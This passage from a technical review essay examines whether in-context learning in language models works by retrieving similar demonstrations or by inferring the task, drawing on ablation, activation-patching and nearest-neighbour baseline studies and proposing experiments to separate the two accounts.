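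The usual induction score doesn't identify the readers reliably. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads that the score picks out keep some of the readers' attention on the first token. Disabling them raised the model's preference for the right label, the opposite of what Crosbie and Shutova found when they removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B. This supports the defender's complaint that experiments based on prefix-matching scores can disable the wrong heads, but it doesn't overturn Crosbie and Shutova's result, because the tasks and models differ.

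### The effect of changing one demonstration

Gao and Gao measure answers by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. An increase of 1 nat multiplies the odds of the correct label by *e*, about 2.7, and an increase of 2 nats multiplies them by about 7.4.

In one experiment, each prompt had six demonstrations. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class but keeping its label, so that "foo" followed a complaint instead of a compliment, lowered Qwen's margin by 2.87 nats on average. This cuts the odds of the right label by a factor of about 18. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class raised the margin by 0.08 nats, which increases the odds by about 8%. The paper concludes that only the class of a demonstration affects the answer.

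The contrast shows that class matters a great deal, but other properties of the sentence could matter too. If the new sentence is equally likely to be closer to the query or further from it, its effects will cancel out on average even in a model whose predictions depend on closeness. The average of +0.08 has a 95% interval of −0.07 to +0.23 over 168 prompts, which implies that the effect had a standard deviation of about 1 nat across prompts. So it often mattered which sentence of the right class was in the prompt. Some sentences may have been more similar to the query, or may just have expressed the class more clearly.

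The −2.87 is also for Qwen only. The same kind of change lowered the margin by 0.23 nats in Llama and 0.33 in SmolLM3 on one set of prompts, but by about 2 nats in both on a later set that used rare words as labels, so the size of the effect depends on the prompts. The results table includes the same-class control only for Qwen.

Gao and Gao then measured how much of a class change passes through the readers. They copied the outputs of twenty readers from the prompt with the changed sentence into the original prompt. This reproduced about 60% of the change in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and about half in Llama. Disabling twenty readers in Qwen lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that class-keyed retrieval contributes to the answers, within a narrow setting of two classes, short sentences and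 at most 12 demonstrations.

The circuit also helps to explain why small models tend to ignore flipped labels. Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, first in the usual way and then exchanged, and measured the margin for whichever label the demonstrations called for. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words. These are the results for Qwen3 models:

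| Parameters | Margin with usual labels | Margin with exchanged labels | Part that follows the demonstrations | Part that follows word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Even the smallest model has readers, brakes and a gate. When the labels are swapped, its copying from the demonstrations and its knowledge of word meaning nearly cancel out. Both get stronger as models grow, but copying strengthens faster. In the three models where Gao and Gao looked, the part that follows word meaning lies outside the circuit, so retrieval doesn't fully explain the model's answer even in the setting that suits it best.

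### Which similarity?

Gao and Gao write that in-context learning in their setting "is retrieval", with no step that resembles fitting a rule. The most serious problem for the broader definition is that a reader can find the right label only if it compares sentences on the right feature, and the right feature depends on the task, as it did with the reviews of horror films.

The four sentences below have two sets of labels. The first set records topic, with "foo" for food and "bar" for film. The second records sentiment, with "foo" for praise and "bar" for criticism.

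| Sentence | Labels by topic | Labels by sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was delicious | foo | foo |
| The pasta was wonderful | foo | foo |
| The film was dreadful | bar | bar |
| The film was charming | bar | foo |

The query is "The soup was dreadful". The correct label is "foo" if the task is to classify by topic and "bar" if it is to classify by sentiment. Suppose the model has a fixed measure of similarity. If the sentence about delicious soup is closest, copying its label gives "foo" for both tasks, which is wrong for sentiment. If the sentence about the dreadful film is closest, copying its label gives "bar" for both tasks, which is wrong for topic.

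A weighted vote doesn't help. Let $w_1$ to $w_4$ be the weights of the four sentences, in order. To get both answers right, the model needs

$$w_1 + w_2 > w_3 + w_4 \quad\text{(topic)}, \qquad w_3 > w_1 + w_2 + w_4 \quad\text{(sentiment)}$$

The first condition means that $w_3$ is less than $w_1 + w_2$, and the second means that it is greater. No fixed set of weights satisfies both, whatever measure of similarity the model uses. Switching from topic to sentiment changes only one label, from "bar" to "foo", so the vote for "foo" can only go up, but the right answer changes from "foo" to "bar".

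Suppose instead that some heads match on topic and others on sentiment. Under either labelling, the topic heads would retrieve the soup and the pasta and promote "foo", while the sentiment heads would retrieve the dreadful film and promote "bar". Something would still have to determine which label the model outputs. If the model answers correctly under both labellings, some part of it must have used the labels to infer which feature matters, even if the last step is retrieval.

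The example works because no demonstration is both about food and critical. If the prompt included "The pasta was awful", labeled "foo" in the topic version and "bar" in the sentiment version, copying its label would be right both times. A demonstration that resembles the query in every way has the right label whatever the task is, and long prompts are more likely to contain one. So the objection is strongest for short prompts, and plain retrieval could explain more of many-shot classification.

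Gao and Gao's experiments don't show how a model selects the feature. They tested several distinctions, including topic, sentiment and language (English or Spanish), but took the sentences for the two classes from separate collections and never relabelled the same sentences by a second feature. If one class is about animals and the other about food, ordinary similarity of meaning will usually pick out the right demonstrations. For each task, they found a single direction in the model's activations that separates the classes. But they looked only for the difference between the classes, so the writers may also store other features that the test wouldn't reveal.

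Gao and Gao did find that the model must already represent the feature that defines the classes. When the classes depended on the third letter of a word or on whether a count was odd or even, no number of demonstrations helped. When they manually wrote the class into the activations at the labels and the query, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. This suggests that the readers can use a class that is already represented but can't compute it themselves. In the unaltered model, the difficult part of the task, identifying what the new sentence has in common with the demonstrations, happens before the readers act.

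The closest behavioural test is in an older paper, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), which gave two versions of GPT-3 sixteen demonstrations that fit two rules equally well. In one case, all the reviews labelled 1 were positive film reviews, and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The paper then tested the models on reviews where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. The models showed a strong bias towards sentiment over topic, so they had a default feature when the demonstrations didn't determine which rule to use.

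Si and colleagues next tried to make the models use the other rule, such as one based on the length or source of a text. On average across rules and datasets, adding demonstrations that fit only the intended rule raised the share of answers that followed it from 46.9% to 65.5% in the original GPT-3, and from 30.5% to 51.6% in a version with instruction training. Labels can therefore change which feature a model uses, though not reliably in these models. Retrieval could also explain some of this shift, because a model could copy from a close match: the added demonstrations had the same combinations of features as the test items.

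Changing the label words is more informative. When the labels named the intended feature, such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1, the share of answers that followed that feature rose by 15.6 percentage points in the original GPT-3 and 24.4 in the other version. The inputs and their grouping stayed the same, so a model with a fixed measure of similarity would have copied from the same demonstrations as before. The words probably helped the models recognise the task.

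Cho and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, because their circuit retrieves demonstrations that are similar to the query within a "task subspace", meaning only the parts of the vectors relevant to the task. A model could then compare the same sentences by topic in one prompt and by sentiment in another. This would handle the example above, but only if the prompt determines which subspace the model uses. Calling the comparison "task-specific" doesn't explain how the subspace is selected.

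Two other findings by Cho and colleagues hint at where this might happen. Adding demonstrations improved the model's representations of later inputs, so demonstrations do something useful before the model copies any labels. But they measured improvement by agreement with a separate model's general-purpose representations of the same texts, which doesn't show that the relevant feature became more prominent. They also found that label tokens take in the preceding text almost equally strongly whether the label is right or wrong, so that step probably doesn't select the feature by checking which one fits the labels.

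*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives evidence that models hold a compact representation of which relation a prompt calls for. It tested Llama-3-8B on prompts built from several kinds of factual relation. Patching a subspace of about 70 of the 4,096 activation dimensions from a good prompt into a corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the remaining dimensions restored none. Patching in the representation of a different relation moved the answers towards that relation. These results are consistent with the model inferring the relation and then using it to guide later steps, but they don't show whether those steps include retrieving a similar demonstration.

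The broader definition therefore saves part of the explanation. Heads that match on class seem to copy labels in classification, and prefix-matching scores are a poor way to find them. But if heads can match on any feature or role the task requires, the explanation can't predict which demonstrations should matter unless the task is already specified. The explanation then depends on task inference, so it is no longer an alternative to it.

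### Training can favour either mechanism

Broadening the definition can't cover every form of in-context learning, because a model can also use its prompt without looking for matches. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and they varied the number of different chains in the training data.

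A model can predict the next state in two ways. A statistical induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them, which works for any chain, including new ones. A task recognition head instead averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the sequence, which gives a vector that identifies the chain:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

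Here $s_i$ is the state at position *i*, and λ is a learned function that turns each pair into a vector. A later layer combines φ with the current state and looks up the probabilities that the model learned for that chain. Recognition can make good predictions from a shorter sequence, but it fails on new chains when it relies on stored ones.

Which mechanism a model developed depended on the variety of its training data. With fewer than about 94 chains, models learned to recognise the chains and never formed an induction head. With more, they formed one abruptly. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, models should later switch to recognition if training continues for long enough. Above about 7,000, there are too many chains to store, so induction should remain. Gibson and colleagues estimated this upper threshold by extrapolation.

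Patching confirmed that φ carries the identity of the chain. When the researchers took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and put it into a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first chain. The current and earlier states in the sequence stayed the same, so the predictions can't have changed because the model found better matches.

The lower threshold seems to depend on which mechanism develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made recognition easier by telling the model which chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, models that differed only in their random starting weights could end up using either mechanism. A model may therefore rely on one mechanism because it developed first, even if the other would eventually have worked as well.

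Recognition heads can work without memorised chains. A simplified model that used the same averaging but could not match states learned to predict new chains well, provided φ was large enough to hold the whole table of probabilities and training was varied enough. Good performance on an unfamiliar task is therefore not evidence of an induction head, even when matching and copying would solve the task.

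These are tiny models with ten possible tokens, so the thresholds don't carry over to language models. Text contains very common tasks, which a model could store, and endless new combinations, for which matching is more useful. A language model has room for many circuits, so it may well develop both mechanisms. Yin and Steinhardt found heads that began with high induction scores and later contributed to function vectors. This resembles the change in the small models that moved from induction to recognition, but nobody has shown that the two changes have the same cause.

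## What evidence would separate retrieval from task inference?

Several experiments could distinguish retrieval from task inference if researchers choose a measure of similarity in advance, such as the number of shared words.

| Manipulation | Retrieval predicts | Task inference predicts | Main confound | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the demonstrations closest to the query but keep their labels in the prompt | Accuracy falls sharply | Little change while the rule stays clear | The closest demonstrations may also show the rule best | Replace them with less similar ones that show the rule equally well |
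| Exclude the query's answer from the demonstrations | No gain from demonstrations | The gain survives | With few labels, the remaining demonstrations suggest a wrong rule | Use tasks with many possible answers |
| Relabel the same inputs by another feature | Correct answers under one labelling at most | Correct answers under both | A demonstration that matches the query on both features has the right label either way | Leave out such demonstrations |
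| Disable induction heads but spare those that also carry task information | The gain disappears | The gain survives | The heads may not be the ones that match demonstrations, or other heads may take over | Choose heads by how they match real demonstrations, and compare with random heads from the same layers |
| Insert a task representation into a prompt without demonstrations | No gain, because there is nothing to copy | Much of the gain returns | The representation may carry only the format or the permitted labels | Insert one from another task with the same format and labels |

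The control for the first row is hard to achieve with film reviews, because nobody knows exactly how much information each review gives about the rule, but it is easy with numbers. Suppose we give a model the pairs (1, 5), (2, 8) and (9, 29), then ask for the output for 10. The rule is *y* = 3*x* + 2, so the answer is 32. If we replace (9, 29) with (4, 14), the examples still determine the line. A model that copies the output paired with the closest input now answers 14 instead of 29, so its error grows from 3 to 18. A model that has worked out the rule answers 32 both times.

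Experiments that delete similar demonstrations also need to control for prompt length. Zou and colleagues found that, on tasks where similar demonstrations didn't matter much, all their models scored lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Deleting demonstrations from a prompt that long could help the model just by shortening the prompt, which would hide any harm from losing the close matches.

### Prompts on which the accounts give different answers

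Another approach is to write prompts where copying from the closest example gives a different answer from following the rule. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tests 17 models this way. The model has to combine parts of the prompt to get the correct answer, while the competing answer comes from the closest example. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between.

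The answer may differ between language models. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the composed answer. Familiar wording doesn't explain it either, since the models kept the same order when the experimenters used arbitrary codes or a version in Southern Quechua. Deleting the closest example weakened the copied answer, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect.

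A model may also switch methods depending on the prompt. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a model's answer follows the label of any demonstration very close to the query. When the prompt contained the test input itself, the model copied its label in most cases, including wrong labels. This shows retrieval when a near-duplicate is available, but it doesn't show what the model does on the same task when the nearest demonstration is only loosely related to the query, as in most prompts.

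### A retrieval baseline

The most direct test is to build a system that can only retrieve, give it the same demonstrations as the language model, and see whether the two behave alike. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that represents text *x* inside the model. The baseline then predicts

$$\hat{y}_n = \arg\max_y \sum_{i \le n,\; y_i = y} \exp\big(\beta\, h(x)\cdot h(x_i)\big)$$

which is the weighted vote over the first *n* demonstrations. The experimenter chooses the layer that supplies $h$, and the sharpness β, on separate data, then plots the accuracy of the baseline and the model as *n* grows.

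One test is to compare the model's accuracy with that of a nearest-neighbour baseline as examples are added to the prompt. If the model retrieves similar examples, the two accuracy curves should rise together, and the model should make the same mistakes as the baseline. If it infers the rule, its curve should rise early and flatten once the examples make the rule clear, while the baseline keeps improving as closer neighbours are added. The labels should be meaningless words, because otherwise the model can start far above the baseline just from what it learned about a word like "positive" during pretraining.

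None of the published comparisons below does all of this. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) comes close to doing the part that involves accuracy curves. It compares three language models with a nearest-neighbour classifier on six datasets, using the 1, 10, 20 or 30 training examples most similar to each query. Similarity is measured with Sentence-BERT, a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. The table gives accuracies for four of the datasets, and the last column shows how closely GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour classifier agreed when given 20 examples.

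| Dataset | Nearest neighbours (1, 10, 20, 30) | GPT-4o-mini (1, 10, 20, 30) | Llama-3.1-8B (1, 10, 20, 30) | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 85, 88, 88, 87% | 83, 89, 89, 89% | 84, 88, 88, 89% | 0.86 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68, 72, 73, 73% | 92, 92, 92, 92% | 80, 90, 92, 92% | 0.46 |
| SemEval-2019 (offensive language) | 39, 46, 48, 47% | 58, 70, 73, 74% | 51, 62, 65, 66% | 0.32 |
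| AuTexTification (machine-written text) | 54, 59, 58, 59% | 52, 58, 58, 55% | 55, 54, 55, 54% | −0.02 |

The agreement measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of queries on which two systems give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none beyond chance.

On AuTexTification, GPT-4o-mini and the baseline were equally accurate at 20 demonstrations but agreed no more often than expected by chance. Matching accuracy curves are therefore poor evidence that two systems work the same way. On AG News, the two agreed closely. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over four equally common topics, kappa would be only about 0.72, so they share more mistakes than their accuracies imply. Retrieval would explain the shared mistakes, but some news stories may just be hard for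 any classifier.

The AG News result has a more serious problem. The baseline takes a majority vote over all the demonstrations in the prompt, but Sentence-BERT selected those demonstrations for their similarity to the query before the language model ran. A model that always gave the most common label in the prompt, regardless of the query, would agree with the baseline perfectly. Weighting the votes by similarity hardly changed the baseline's accuracy, so that version has much the same problem. A fair test would need randomly sampled demonstrations, so that the model had to find the similar ones itself.

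Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that models behave like nearest-neighbour classifiers when the demonstrations are relevant and fall back on knowledge from training when they aren't. When humans rated the demonstrations, relevance accounted for up to 63% of the variation in agreement, but this figure comes from only six datasets. They acknowledge that they haven't shown cause, and propose giving the same model good and bad demonstrations for the same dataset. The film review results fit their account, since GPT-4o-mini scored 92% with a single demonstration and didn't improve with more.

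Artificial functions remove the advantage of prior knowledge. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) used strings of zeros and ones, labelled by a new rule drawn for each prompt. For example, a conjunction might give 1 only when the second bit is 1 and the fifth is 0. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B matched or beat a nearest-neighbour baseline on strings of up to 7 bits. At 15 bits, GPT-4 was slightly ahead of the baseline.

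That margin is too thin to show that GPT-4 inferred the rules. With 7 bits there are only 128 possible strings, so close matches are easy to find. Small transformers trained from scratch on such functions beat the baseline by a much wider margin. On 28-bit conjunctions with about 70 examples, they scored 100% and nearest neighbours scored 81.3%. Nearest neighbours did better when the inputs had ten bits and the label depended on whether exactly one of two hidden bits was on. It scored 81.7%, roughly as expected, because changing one bit at random leaves the label unchanged eight times in ten. The transformer scored 53.7%, so it evidently wasn't searching for neighbours on this task, which would have given a much higher score.

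Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on text has the components needed for nearest-neighbour search. They froze the weights of GPT-2, trained only a new input layer and output layer around it, and gave it strings whose labels followed the nearest-neighbour rule. It learned to predict the labels almost perfectly, and some of its heads attended to the label of the closest earlier string. A model of the same size with random frozen weights did little better than chance. Training on text therefore produces components that can do this search, although the new input layer may have encoded the strings in a form that suits them.

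Ordinary language models can also do worse than the baseline. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports accuracies on tables of data for nearest neighbours and a Qwen model:

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Nearest neighbours | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 32 → 512 | 85.2% → 98.2% | 76.4% → 81.1% |
| Splice | 8 → 512 | 46.2% → 67.2% | 41.1% → 48.7% |
| Sylvine | 8 → 512 | 50.7% → 70.7% | 60.7% → 59.9% |

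Qwen hardly benefited from demonstrations that kept helping the baseline, so it wasn't doing anything close to this neighbour search. But this doesn't show that Qwen inferred a rule, because a model that had inferred the right one would have done much better. Qwen may be bad at reading rows of numbers as text.

### How the baseline can hide task inference

All of these baselines measure similarity outside the language model. A defender of retrieval can object that the model may have a better measure of its own, and the results of Han and colleagues suggest how much that could matter. Using the same kind of vote on SST-2, they compared similarity from GPT-J's own attention with similarity from two separate sentence encoders. The encoders gave 50.3% and 52.3%, about chance. The best attention head gave 78.9%, close to the 80.5% that their comparison lists for GPT-J itself. On a second set of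 film reviews, the head scored 69.2%, GPT-J 67.1% and the encoders about 50%. (On offensive tweets the encoders did slightly better than both.)

A baseline that uses the model's own similarity can therefore match the model much more closely. A close match doesn't show that the model answers by retrieving, because the representation may already contain the answer. In an extreme case, $h(x)$ is a single number, the model's estimate of the probability that a review is positive. Suppose the query gets 0.9 and the demonstrations get 0.95, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The query's closest neighbours are the positive reviews, so the baseline copies their label, and it will be right whenever the model has classified the sentiment correctly. The model did that classification when it computed $h$, and the baseline only translates the result into the label used in the prompt.

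*kNN Prompting* (2023) illustrates the problem, although it aims to improve accuracy rather than explain in-context learning. Its method classifies a text by comparing the language model's output for that text with its outputs for labelled training examples. With a 13-billion-parameter model, this averaged 82.7% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 77.7% for ordinary prompting. With four times as many training examples, it averaged 84.9%. A nearest-neighbour method can thus be more accurate than ordinary prompting of the same model, but the outputs it compares are produced only after all the model's processing.

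One remedy is to build the baseline three times with different representations:

- the vector for each text when the model reads it alone
- the vector for the same text after demonstrations of an unrelated task
- the vector for the same text in the actual prompt

The vector for a text read alone can encode sentiment, topic and other features learned in training, but not which of these the task depends on. If the baseline matches the model using these vectors, retrieval with a fixed similarity measure is a good explanation. If it matches only with vectors from the actual prompt, the demonstrations must have changed which texts count as similar. The version with unrelated demonstrations tests whether this change comes from the task or just from having other text before the input. Relabelling the same inputs would then show whether the labels cause the change.

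The improved representations that Cho and colleagues report in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* give some reason to expect a difference. But they didn't run this comparison, so nobody knows how much the improvement would raise the accuracy of a retrieval baseline.

### Why a fall in accuracy doesn't measure retrieval's share

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gets 40% of queries right without demonstrations and 85% with them, and that its accuracy falls to 70% when an experimenter removes the demonstrations most similar to each query. The model keeps 30 points of its 45-point gain. The 15 points it loses, a third of the gain, may not be the share that retrieval accounts for.

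Assume for the moment that removing the neighbours disables retrieval completely and changes nothing else. To find the share, we would still need the accuracy in a fourth condition, in which the model can retrieve but can't infer the task. Call this $A_R$. The interaction between the mechanisms is

$$I = A_{\text{both}} - A_T - A_R + A_0 = 85 - 70 - A_R + 40 = 55 - A_R$$

where $A_T$ is accuracy with task inference alone and $A_0$ is accuracy without demonstrations. Removing the neighbours tells us nothing about $A_R$, and very different values are possible:

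| Accuracy with retrieval alone ($A_R$) | Gain from retrieval alone | Gain from task inference alone | Interaction | What the mechanisms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15 points | 30 points | 0 | They contribute separately |
| 80% | 40 points | 30 points | −25 | Each covers for much of the other |
| 40% | 0 points | 30 points | +15 | Retrieval helps only once the model has inferred the task |

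Removing the neighbours loses 15 points in every row, but we can call those 15 points the retrieval share only in the top row. In the middle row, retrieval alone could produce 40 of the 45 points, but task inference makes up for most of them once the neighbours are gone. Averaging the 15-point loss with the points retrieval could produce alone would give 27.5 points in the middle row and 7.5 in the bottom one, but would hide that the mechanisms depend on each other.

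The assumption behind the table is also too generous to retrieval, because the nearest demonstrations give the model information about the task as well as something to copy. Suppose the experimenter replaces them with less similar ones that show the rule equally well, and accuracy is 79%. Then the information about the rule recovered 9 of the 15 lost points, and only the other 6 depended on similarity.

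The remaining 30 points aren't all due to task inference either. Without the closest demonstrations, the model can still copy from the next closest. Some of the gain may not depend on input-label pairs. Min and colleagues found that models could keep up to 95% of their gain when the prompt contained only inputs or only labels, as long as the format was right. Such a prompt has no labelled examples to retrieve, but it shows what kind of text to expect or what answers to give. An experiment should therefore compare against this kind of prompt as well as an empty one.

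The experimenter should also compare results query by query, because average accuracy hides changes that cancel out. A fall from 85% to 70% could mean that 15 queries in every 100 changed from right to wrong, or that 25 did so while 10 changed from wrong to right. Those 10 would be cases where a close neighbour had led the model to a wrong answer, and they are some of the best evidence for copying.

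### Backup mechanisms

The middle row of the table is plausible, because other parts of a model often compensate when researchers disable a head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this by comparing the actual change in the correct token's score with the change expected from losing the head's own contribution. To use invented numbers again, if a head contributes 1 unit and the score falls by only 0.4, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.6. The effect appeared across model sizes and families, especially for heads in later layers, but the repair was incomplete.

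The compensation can come from different sources. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small on sentences that should end with one of two people's names. When researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads take over some of the copying. Negative heads, which usually lower the probability of a name the model is about to repeat, also lower it less because there is less copying to suppress. Two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this case, so part of the recovery doesn't come from a spare copy of the circuit.

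Disabling induction heads can therefore leave accuracy almost unchanged even if the model was using them. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations of induction heads spare the top function-vector heads, so retrieval would look unimportant if those heads could compensate for its loss. Disabling task heads could likewise understate their role, since retrieval might compensate. Cho and colleagues found that their retrieval circuit dominated but that other routes operated in parallel. In *From Copying to Composition*, disabling heads that favour the copied answer reduced the models' copying but did not remove their bias towards it. No set of five heads in that study accounted for most of the effect of blocking the relevant tokens.

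Even without any repair, disabling two or three heads would look harmless if the work is spread over many. Gao and Gao found that no single head in their circuit directly changed the answer's score by more than 0.2 nats, so a preference of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The same circuit contains brake heads, and removing these nearly tripled the model's margin for the right label but biased the model towards the most recent label. If some parts push against the answer, the effects of disabling each part separately need not add up to the whole gain.

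Disabling both mechanisms, separately and together, is a better test. If disabling either one alone barely reduces the gain from in-context examples, but disabling both removes it, each mechanism was compensating for the loss of the other. The experimenter also has to disable the same total number of random heads for comparison, because any large ablation damages a model.

### Combining behaviour, patching and ablation

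Much of the disagreement arises because studies used different tasks and models. A decisive experiment would apply all three methods to one task in one model. Two prompts with the same sentences, labeled by topic in one and by sentiment in the other, would suit this well because each sentence would be in the same position in both.

1. **Behaviour.** Check that the model answers correctly under both labellings, with no demonstration that matches the query on both features. A model with a fixed measure of similarity fails here, and the remaining steps apply only to models that pass.
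2. **Patching.** Copy the task representation from the topic prompt into the sentiment prompt. Record whether the answer changes, and whether the heads that read labels now attend to different demonstrations.
3. **Patching with the readers held.** Repeat the patch while keeping the outputs of those heads at their original values. This shows whether the change has to pass through them.
4. **Ablation.** Disable the heads that read labels and the heads that carry the task representation, separately and then together, with random heads for comparison.

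If the patch changes both the attention and the answer, and holding the readers fixed cancels the change in the answer, then the model infers the task and carries it out by retrieval. If the answer still changes with the readers fixed, the task representation affects the answer by a route that doesn't depend on retrieval. The double ablation then shows whether either route can compensate for the loss of the other.

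Patching also needs a safeguard, because some results are guaranteed by the experiment's design. Gao and Gao exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then copied the keys and values at the label positions from that prompt into the original. Doing this in every layer was bound to reproduce the whole 7.18-nat change in Qwen's answer, as it would in any transformer, because the two prompts differ only at those positions. The values in layers 21 to 29 alone carried 86% of the change, which is more informative because it shows where the model reads the labels.

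Gao and Gao's study comes closest to the combination described here. It measured behaviour and used patching and ablation on the same tasks in the same three models, and it confirmed every chosen set of heads on fresh prompts. But these models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and Gao and Gao say their study doesn't cover long-form tasks or matching among many classes.

There is little evidence from inside larger models. Cho and colleagues examined the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but usually with only four demonstrations. Prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations produce the largest gains, but researchers have studied them almost entirely through the models' answers. Bertsch and colleagues, for example, could test Claude 3.5 Sonnet only through its developer's interface. Patching and ablation require access to a model's activations, so only the developers can run these tests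 on the strongest commercial models, unless they give outsiders that access.

Open-ended tasks have no agreed retrieval baseline. In classification, the baseline is to copy the label of the closest demonstration. A model summarising a new article can't reuse the closest demonstration's summary, but it might copy its length, tone or order of points. To test for retrieval, researchers would first have to specify which of these features they expect the model to copy, then change them in only the closest demonstration and see whether the new summary changes too. They would also have to trace the mechanism over hundreds of generated words, whereas most experiments on model internals so far look at the first word of the answer.
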